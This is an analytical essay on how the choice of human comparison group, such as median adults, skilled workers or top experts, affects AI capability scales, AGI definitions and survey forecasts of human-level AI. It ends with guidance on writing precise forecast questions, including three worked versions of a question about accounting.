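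On this account, an occupation's wage is a poor measure of how hard it is to automate, because automation can raise or lower the wage. Suppose a test contains 50 translation jobs and 50 legal jobs, each worth $100, and a system can do all the translation and none of the legal work. It scores 50% by value. If competition from AI then cuts the price of a translation job to $25, the system can do $1,250 of the $6,250 total, and its score falls to 20% even though it can do the same work as before.

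Researchers could avoid this by fixing prices at their level in some earlier year. The score would then not change when AI cut prices, but it would still measure the value of work in that year rather than its difficulty.

### The share of humanity that would succeed

Romero and colleagues rate a task by how few people in the world could do it. If a share *p* of the world's population would succeed, the task's level is −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*) for some base *B*. With base 10, a task is at level 1 if one person in 10 could do it, level 2 if one in 100 could, and level 3 if one in 1,000 could. A bookkeeping task and a welding task at level 3 would therefore require equally rare abilities, even if no one had ever compared bookkeepers with welders.

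To build such scales, Romero and colleagues collected questions that large groups of people had already answered, including some from the international school tests PISA and TIMSS and from ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests. A language model rated how much each question requires each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge, using written descriptions of each level. Other language models then estimated what share of the world's population would answer each question correctly.

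One PISA question, for example, gives a formula relating the length of a man's steps to the number he takes per minute, and asks for his walking speed. In the sample, 19% of the 15-year-olds got it right. The language model is given the question, a description of these students and the 19% figure, and estimates the percentage of people worldwide who would get it right in 2025.

The written descriptions used a base of 10 for every scale, meaning each level should be ten times rarer than the one below. Romero and colleagues tested this assumption by measuring how quickly the estimated success rate falls from level to level. The results varied greatly. The last column of the table shows how many times more people would succeed at level 2 than at level 4.

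| What the question demands | Fitted base | Level 2 successes for each success at level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume (how long the task takes) | 32 | About 1,000 |
| Attention | 17 | About 300 |
| Metacognition (such as knowing what one doesn't know) | 6.7 | 45 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | 26 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | 3 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | 1.6 |

A system that rose from level 2 to level 4 in knowledge would therefore have made much less progress, relative to people, than one that made the same rise in volume. Converting the levels to a base-10 scale, using the fitted bases, can correct for this. One step in volume equals 1.5 steps on that scale, one in knowledge equals 0.7, and one in spatial reasoning equals 0.1.

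However, each base comes from a line through at most five averages, and some of the lines fit poorly. For questions about what other people think and feel, the line sloped the wrong way, probably because the study had too few hard examples. The study also excluded every question with a picture, which may be why spatial reasoning barely seems to get harder from one level to the next.

None of the questions came from people's jobs either. To place an occupation on these scales, researchers would have to rate its tasks using the same descriptions and assume that the bases fitted to school and reasoning questions still apply.

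### Can language models stand in for human testers?

The method relies on language models to estimate how well people would do. Romero and colleagues checked this by giving models the success rate of one group, such as older test takers, and asking them to predict the rate for all test takers. The table compares the models' predictions with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the two rates are equal.

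| | ICAR reasoning questions | TIMSS school questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the five models | 3 to 4 percentage points | 12 to 16 points |
| Average error with no adjustment | 7 points | 13 points |
| Correlation of the models' predictions with actual rates | 0.92 to 0.98 | 0.53 to 0.71 |
| Correlation with no adjustment | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The models roughly halved the error on ICAR but added mostly noise on TIMSS. On TIMSS, two models did slightly better than making no adjustment and three did worse, and all five models' predictions were less closely related to the actual rates.

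The errors on TIMSS also differed between groups of countries. The correlation was about 0.59 for a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but only 0.02 for another that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues attribute this to cultural distance from the models' training data and to differences in what schools teach. This is a serious weakness in a method for describing the whole world, since most people live outside the English-speaking countries where it works best.

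Estimating the world's success rate is also much harder than this check, in which the smaller group was part of the larger one and had taken the same test. Nobody knows the true rate for the world, so the models' estimates can only be compared with one another, and they disagree. On ICAR, one model's estimates for the world differed from the test takers' actual rates by 17 percentage points on average, and another's by 34, so the two models' estimates must have differed from each other by at least about 17 points on average.

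Small errors in estimating how many people have a skill matter most when the skill is rare. If 50% of people can answer a question and a model estimates 47%, the question's level on a base-10 logarithmic scale barely changes, from 0.30 to 0.33. If 4% can answer it and the model estimates 1%, the error is again 3 percentage points, but the level rises from 1.4 to 2. Most professional skills are rarer than this. An average error of 3 points is therefore good enough for arithmetic that half of adults can do, but it would make an estimate for auditing or surgery almost meaningless. For those skills, counting the people who practise them would be a better start.

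### One index for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The framework behind it, called the Rosetta Stone, assumes that each model has one level of capability and each benchmark one level of difficulty. If enough models have scores on overlapping benchmarks, the framework can rank two models that were never tested on the same one.

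General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* added groups of people to this framework as if they were AI models. The strongest model in its database was GPT-5, which scored 2.81, so the comparison leaves out the much stronger models released since.

| Human group | Score | Comparison with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Average human (mostly online crowd workers) | 0.55 | Passed in late 2022 |
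| Skilled generalist (educated in another field) | 1.54 | Slightly below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Equal to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Slightly above GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

The order is plausible, but most groups' positions rest on only two to four scores, from studies with different rules. One of the skilled generalists' scores on a mathematics benchmark comes from a single computer science student. The top performers' position depends on scores from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a leading player of a game of identifying places from photographs. The experts' committee score on a finance benchmark measures how often experts agreed with one another, not how well they did the work.

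The groups also mix occupations. "Domain expert" covers physicists on one test and biologists on another, so a system that matches this group on average might be well ahead of one profession and behind another. A reader objected that AI cannot have passed the average human, because average humans still have jobs. The lab replied that the scores measure accuracy on closed technical questions and do not show that a model can replace anyone.

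*Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) instead uses nine separate scales, including language, social interaction, problem solving, vision and manipulation of objects. Each scale has five levels, from tasks AI has done for years to full human ability. The OECD rated the best systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale, but those ratings are now out of date.

Separate scales make it easier to see why a system might suit one occupation and not another. A nurse needs social interaction and manipulation much more than a bookkeeper does. Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles also score abilities separately. But the OECD's levels are only rankings. Level 3 in language is not necessarily as impressive as level 3 in vision, so an average of the two would have no clear meaning.

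### What is hard for people and what is hard for AI

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab got its plausible ranking only after removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. The removed benchmarks include common-sense questions and simple visual puzzles, which researchers had often designed to be easy for people but hard for AI. The framework estimates difficulty mainly from AI models' results, so a high score on these questions counted as a sign of great capability. Average humans had taken many of these tests, while experts had mostly taken hard science tests.

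Missing data explain part of this result. When the lab assumed that experts would get full marks wherever average humans scored above 90%, most expert groups moved back above the average human. But the average human's score was still implausibly high, and the lab thinks this is because average humans have no scores on the hardest tests. Removing the eight benchmarks restores the expected order by leaving out the tasks on which people and AI differ most, and those tasks may be central to jobs such as caring for children or waiting tables.

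The same problem affects every scale that treats difficulty as a single quantity. Loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen would be near the bottom of Romero and colleagues' scale because most adults can do it, but near the top of a scale based on how hard tasks are for robots. METR found a smaller example in its own software. Adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer less than five minutes, but AI models failed in all 30 attempts, even though they could do some tasks that took people hours.

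Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every step is the same size. Scores can still rank systems. If one system does better than another on nearly every accounting task, it is probably better at accounting. But if a system scored 70 in accounting and 60 in nursing, that would not show it was closer to replacing accountants than nurses, because the 30 points it missed in accounting might include the one task that accountants cannot hand over.

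## How does the choice of humans change forecasts of human-level AI?

Choosing more capable people as the benchmark can move a forecast by several years. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AI to match the most exceptional human thinking three to six years after it can do what most people do. But the choice of tasks, question wording and forecasters can all matter more. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected that machines could do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, although both questions compared machines with "human workers".

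Many of these forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that is at least as capable as people across a wide range of tasks. Definitions of AGI differ on which people the AI is compared with.

### The people in the definitions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described AGI in 2023 as equivalent to "a median human that you could hire as a coworker", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI*. This mixes two benchmarks. "Median human" suggests all adults, but companies hire from a selected group, such as accountants for an accounting job. In 2022 Altman had described AGI as a remote coworker who could do anything at a computer, including learning to be a doctor. That may be a much stricter standard, since the median adult might not be able to become a doctor.

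*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) compares AI only with adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would judge a system's English writing against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A "Competent AGI" must reach at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most non-physical tasks, and the "Expert" level starts at the 90th. The level below Competent, "Emerging", only requires a system to equal or slightly outperform an unskilled person. Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at that level in September 2023. By their definitions, AI had therefore already matched unskilled people across a wide range of tasks, but not the median skilled adult.

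*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a 2026 proposal by Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, uses a wider group. Its benchmark is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want the sample to capture the full range of human ability, but they also want people in it to have the knowledge that adults usually gain through formal education. Legg, Morris and Allan Dafoe co-authored both DeepMind papers, so even the same researchers have used different reference classes.

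*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "a well-educated adult" as its benchmark. It scores AI systems on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, mathematics and long-term memory, and a total of 100% means AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, so its total does not mean that it outperformed 57% of adults.

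Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish human-level AI from "economy-level AI". Their definition of human-level AI covers abilities that well-educated people often have, not the specialized knowledge of every profession. A system could therefore meet this definition and still be worse at accounting than the median accountant.

Legg has two standards, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers the entire range of human cognition, including achievements such as developing new scientific theories or composing symphonies. The median adult scores zero on specialized work, but minimal AGI avoids this problem by excluding such work. Morris and colleagues avoid it by comparing AI only with people who have the relevant skill.

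A 2019 survey of AI researchers used the median worker as its benchmark. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the survey, defines human-level machine intelligence as machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than "the median human paid to do that task" in 2019. The tasks are those in O*NET, and different systems can do different tasks, such as bookkeeping and welding.

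| Definition | People | Work | Level required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's coworker (2023) | People a company could hire | Not specified | Median |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Adults with the relevant skill | Most non-physical tasks | Median |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A well-educated adult | Ten cognitive abilities | Full marks |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Most people | Cognitive tasks that most people do | Typical performance |
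| Legg's full AGI | All people, including the most exceptional | All cognitive tasks | The best human achievements |
| Human-level machine intelligence (*Forecasting AI Progress*) | People paid to do each task | More than 90% of O*NET tasks | Median |

### Cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues propose describing a system with a cognitive profile instead of a single score. The profile gives the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms in each of ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. A system might be at the 95th percentile in reasoning but the 20th in social cognition.

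They expect a system below the median in any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations, and one above the median in all ten faculties to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample. Requiring it to beat the best person in every faculty would be stricter, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

According to Burnell and colleagues, a system above the median in all ten faculties can match at least half of the sample. This is true in each faculty, but the half it matches may be different people each time. If scores in any two faculties have a correlation of 0.5, only 1 person in 11 is below the median in all ten, by the same arithmetic as for ten work tasks. If a system is just above the median in every faculty, the other 10 people would beat it in at least one, or come very close. The claim about the 99th percentile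 is more accurate, because at most 1% of people can beat such a system in each faculty, so at most 10% can beat it in at least one.

A system's rank can change a lot with the reference class. Suppose 20 of 100 adults did not finish upper secondary education, and a system outperforms 15 of them and 35 of the other 80 on a memory test. The system is at the 50th percentile of all adults. If researchers leave out the 20, as Burnell and colleagues would, the system falls to the 44th percentile, since 35 is about 44% of 80.

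The effect is much larger for skills that few people have, such as bookkeeping. A system could outperform nearly everyone in the sample and still fall short of the Competent level, which is measured only against people with the skill. Cognitive profiles mostly avoid this problem because nearly everyone has some memory, attention and reasoning ability. For the same reason, they are little help in judging whether a system can do a skilled job. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing systems on their intended work as well.

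### Too strict or too lenient?

In 2023 Legg defined AGI as AI that is better than typical people at virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. He added that some people wanted to set the bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it".

The case against such a high bar is that people are our main example of general intelligence, yet no person could meet it. If AGI must do anything that any person can do, it has to match the best physicists, composers and programmers all at once, so "human-level" would describe an ability that no human has. A strict definition can also mislead the public. Someone who hears that AGI is decades away may conclude that AI is nowhere near ordinary human ability, when it may only be far from matching the best people in every field.

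Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI, replied that Legg was lowering the standard. Nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic, because a calculator is supposed to be right every time. Marcus thinks AGI should likewise do what people ask, and recognize and decline what it cannot do. Beating untrained people may also show little if the machine has memorized much of the material.

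Marcus had earlier proposed a definition of AGI based on flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability, along with five tests. Ordinary people can pass three of them: understanding a film, understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Most people cannot pass the other two, which were writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and converting mathematical proofs into symbolic form. Marcus later co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its benchmark. This is more demanding than Legg's typical person but far less demanding than a genius in every field.

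Marcus says that even a calculator better than the best human would not be good enough if it made mistakes. This is a good argument for requiring reliability, but it does not support a particular reference class. A maximum error rate would address his concern more directly than replacing the median adult with the median accountant.

The stronger objection is that the median untrained adult is too low a benchmark for work. Companies use trained auditors, so a system that audits accounts better than the median adult may still be useless to them. Legg's minimal AGI isn't meant to be good enough for such jobs. The two sides disagree less once they separate general intelligence from the ability to replace workers, as Hendrycks and colleagues do. A machine could be generally intelligent and still unable to replace workers, while a set of specialized machines could replace them without general intelligence.

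### Would training settle the dispute?

A possible compromise is the trained median adult, who has had the training that a job normally requires. In most skilled jobs, this benchmark is far above zero but does not require genius. Altman's coworker who could learn to be a doctor is a similar idea. Morris and colleagues discuss another similar idea, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan's definition of AGI as AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can.

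The difficulty of the benchmark depends heavily on how much training the humans receive. After a month of training, the median adult could probably play a reasonable game of chess or run a shop till, but could not audit a company. Allowing a full accounting course would make the benchmark much harder.

The compromise fails for jobs that most people could not learn. Suppose 60% of adults would drop out of medical school or fail. If the benchmark includes them, the median adult never becomes a doctor, and an AI system again has to beat only someone who cannot do the job. Excluding them would avoid this, but the remaining graduates are a selected group.

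Giving a machine equivalent training is also hard. A language model's training data probably includes more about accounting than any student will read, so testing the model straight away would reward this earlier training. Testing how well it learns would require material that is new to both the model and the students, such as the procedures of a fictional company.

Even with a fair test, the trained median adult would be a better benchmark for an AI's general ability than for its ability to replace staff, because employers choose among trained people. It is also currently a poor basis for forecasts, because nobody has measured how such adults perform.

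### How much later is full AGI?

Legg gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. If minimal AGI arrived in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Two people who agreed with Legg could still give dates up to six years apart if one used "AGI" to mean the minimal version and the other the full one. In November 2026 he provisionally raised the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 to 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

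The gap of three to six years is one person's estimate, and it does not isolate the effect of choosing different humans, because full AGI has to do more kinds of tasks as well as match more exceptional people.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

A much larger gap appeared in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage.

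Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reached 10% in 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, and 50% in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A few very early or very late forecasts can shift an average curve, so these dates are not the median respondent's.

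The gap also appeared in two earlier surveys, as *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* shows.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

This is surprising because an occupation is either a collection of tasks or one large, complicated task. If machines can do every task better than people, they should also be able to do every occupation. The choice of humans cannot explain the gap, because both questions refer to "human workers" without specifying whether this means the median worker or the best one.

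Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may have ignored the instructions and thought about when employers would adopt the machines, or counted physical work as part of occupations but not tasks.

Each of these explanations has problems. *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* argues that few respondents probably read the questions closely enough for the wording about disruption to matter so much. The adoption explanation implies that people would keep their jobs for more than 50 years after machines could do them better and more cheaply. The physical explanation implies that robots would need more than 50 years to match human hands, even with help from very advanced AI.

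The examples respondents saw may also have influenced their answers. Before the question about every task, they considered four of 39 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. Before the question about every occupation, they considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. They expected surgery and AI research to take longer than any of the 39 tasks.

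*High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* argues that the gap most likely comes from how people interpret "task". People may think of a task as narrow and well specified, whereas an occupation also includes broad and vague responsibilities. This fits the evidence that success on separate tasks does not guarantee success in a job. Researchers could test this explanation by asking the same people both questions, or by checking whether those who saw easier examples gave earlier dates for every task.

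Another difference in wording had a large effect, even though it did not change what machines had to do. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents how likely a milestone was by given years, and the other half by what year it would reach given probabilities. For machines being able to do every task, the first method gave a 50% chance after 34 years, or around 2057, and the second after 17 years, or around 2040. The published date of 2047 gives both methods equal weight.

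AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combined the answers about tasks and occupations and used the median forecast instead of the average, which gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2073. Combining the answers makes sense only if the two questions mean the same thing, because otherwise 2073 is not a forecast for either one.

The 2116 date deserves especially little confidence. Respondents who gave probabilities for certain years considered only the next 50 years, so any later date comes from extending a curve beyond their answers. The curve also assumes that full automation will eventually happen.

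### Newer surveys

Two surveys from 2026 used more precise definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a panel in April and May. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of that occupation's useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as human labor, and it is compared with people's performance in 2025.

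The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047. It would be wrong to report this as a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying the experts' figures gives 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. They also gave a 75% chance of it happening by 2065 if it happened before 2100, which is 60% overall, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. (These are approximations, because each figure is a separate median.)

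*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collected answers from 59 people in February. It defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2033. Unlike the panel's definition, this one includes physical work, and one respondent would have given dates one to three years earlier if the definition had covered only computer jobs.

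The people who answered probably explain part of the difference. They were attending a summit on risks to humanity's survival, and people who think AGI is far away are less likely to work on such risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a clearer comparison because it describes another group, mostly junior AI professionals, who considered the same milestone as AI researchers did, machines doing every task. Half of the group expected it by 2030, compared with the researchers' date of 2047, though the surveys' dates and methods also differ.

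A stricter human benchmark does not always mean a later date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict when a company would rather rely entirely on AIs as researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They think this will probably happen in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their benchmark is the best people in the world, but in only one occupation.

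| Forecast | People to match or beat | Work | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | Most people | Typical cognitive tasks | 2028 in the earlier interview, now slightly sooner |
| Lifland and colleagues | The world's best researchers | AI research | 2027 |
| AI safety leaders | Human workers | More than 90% of roles | 2033 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human workers | Every task | 2047 |
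| AI researchers, 2023 | Human workers | Every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 90th-percentile professionals | 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation | Late 2050s |

### How to write a forecast question

Some prominent forecasts still don't define what they predict. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without specifying what would count. The report normally grades its own predictions, and it judged two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong. Its rule is to check every condition in a prediction, not only the easiest, but "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check.

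A question about human-level AI needs a deadline and seven other details.

1. The reference class. State who the people are, how researchers will choose them, and the year of the comparison. Without a year, the benchmark may rise as workers start using AI.
2. The statistic. Choose the median, the mean, another percentile or a failure rate. Say whether "median" means the median score on each task or the person in the middle overall.
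3. The tasks and their weights. List the tasks and say how to combine the scores. A poor list can make a question too strict and too lenient at once. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes a definition on the forecasting site Metaculus that requires robotics but not long-term projects. A system that could do most remote jobs might fail it, and one that could not do them might pass.
4. The human conditions. Specify the time limit, tools, preparation and pay, and whether people can use AI or ask colleagues. Set matching rules for the system, including how many attempts it gets.
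5. The cost. A system that costs three times as much as a person would meet the Forecasting Research Institute's limit but not that of Grace and colleagues, who required machines to be cheaper.
6. The threshold. State how far the system has to exceed the human score, how to treat ties, and how certain the result must be.
7. The judge. Name who will decide, what evidence they will use, and what happens if nobody runs the test.

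A panel vote can settle a question without a dedicated test, but forecasters then have to predict what the panel will think, and their answers can be easy to misread. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* quotes a question that asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. An answer of 30% for rapid progress is a forecast of its share of the vote, not of the chance that it happens. A forecaster could give that answer while certain that rapid progress will lose the vote.

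### Three versions of one forecast

The forecast "AI will beat the median accountant by the end of 2027" leaves out most of these details. The three questions below specify them in different ways.

By December 31, 2027, will an AI system's average score on month-end closing exercises exceed, by any margin, the median score of at least twelve licensed accountants on the same exercises? The accountants work alone, without AI, on unfamiliar files. The system must cost less than the accountants' time, and all work is graded using the test's published marking scheme.

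The answer is already yes for the twelve accountants in Barton's study. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on every attempt and outscored all of them at a small fraction of the cost. If the question were about all US accountants, a strict judge would have to wait for a random sample, although the median accountant could at most tie with a perfect score. The answer for the median adult is also hardly in doubt, even though nobody has tested one, because a tie would require at least half of adults to get everything right.

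**An accountant's computer work.** By the same date, will an AI system outperform the median of 200 randomly chosen people who worked as US accountants in 2025? Each accountant receives one score across the core O*NET tasks for accountants that people can do on a computer, weighted by working time. The accountants use their normal software but no AI, and have a week to get to know the company's files. The system can cost no more than their wages, and its lead must be larger than the margin of error. Other accountants mark the work without knowing who did it. If nobody runs such a test by the deadline, the question has no answer.

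This question is open. Barton's result makes a yes answer more likely, but it covers only a narrow part of the work, and Mercor's harder accounting benchmark has no human scores.

**The whole job.** By the same date, will an AI system handle real clients' accounts for six months with no more serious errors per client than US accountants made in 2025? The clients are chosen at random, and both the system and the accountants have to get any missing information from them. The accountants work under normal conditions and can consult colleagues. Independent auditors decide what counts as a serious error, and one such error means that month's accounts fail, however good the other work is. The system must cost no more than an accountant, including any human checking, and there must be 95% confidence that its error rate is no higher than the accountants'.

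Existing evidence does not settle this question either, and a short test could not. The question also uses the average error rate instead of the median accountant's record, which, like the median driver's, may contain no failures and so be impossible to beat.
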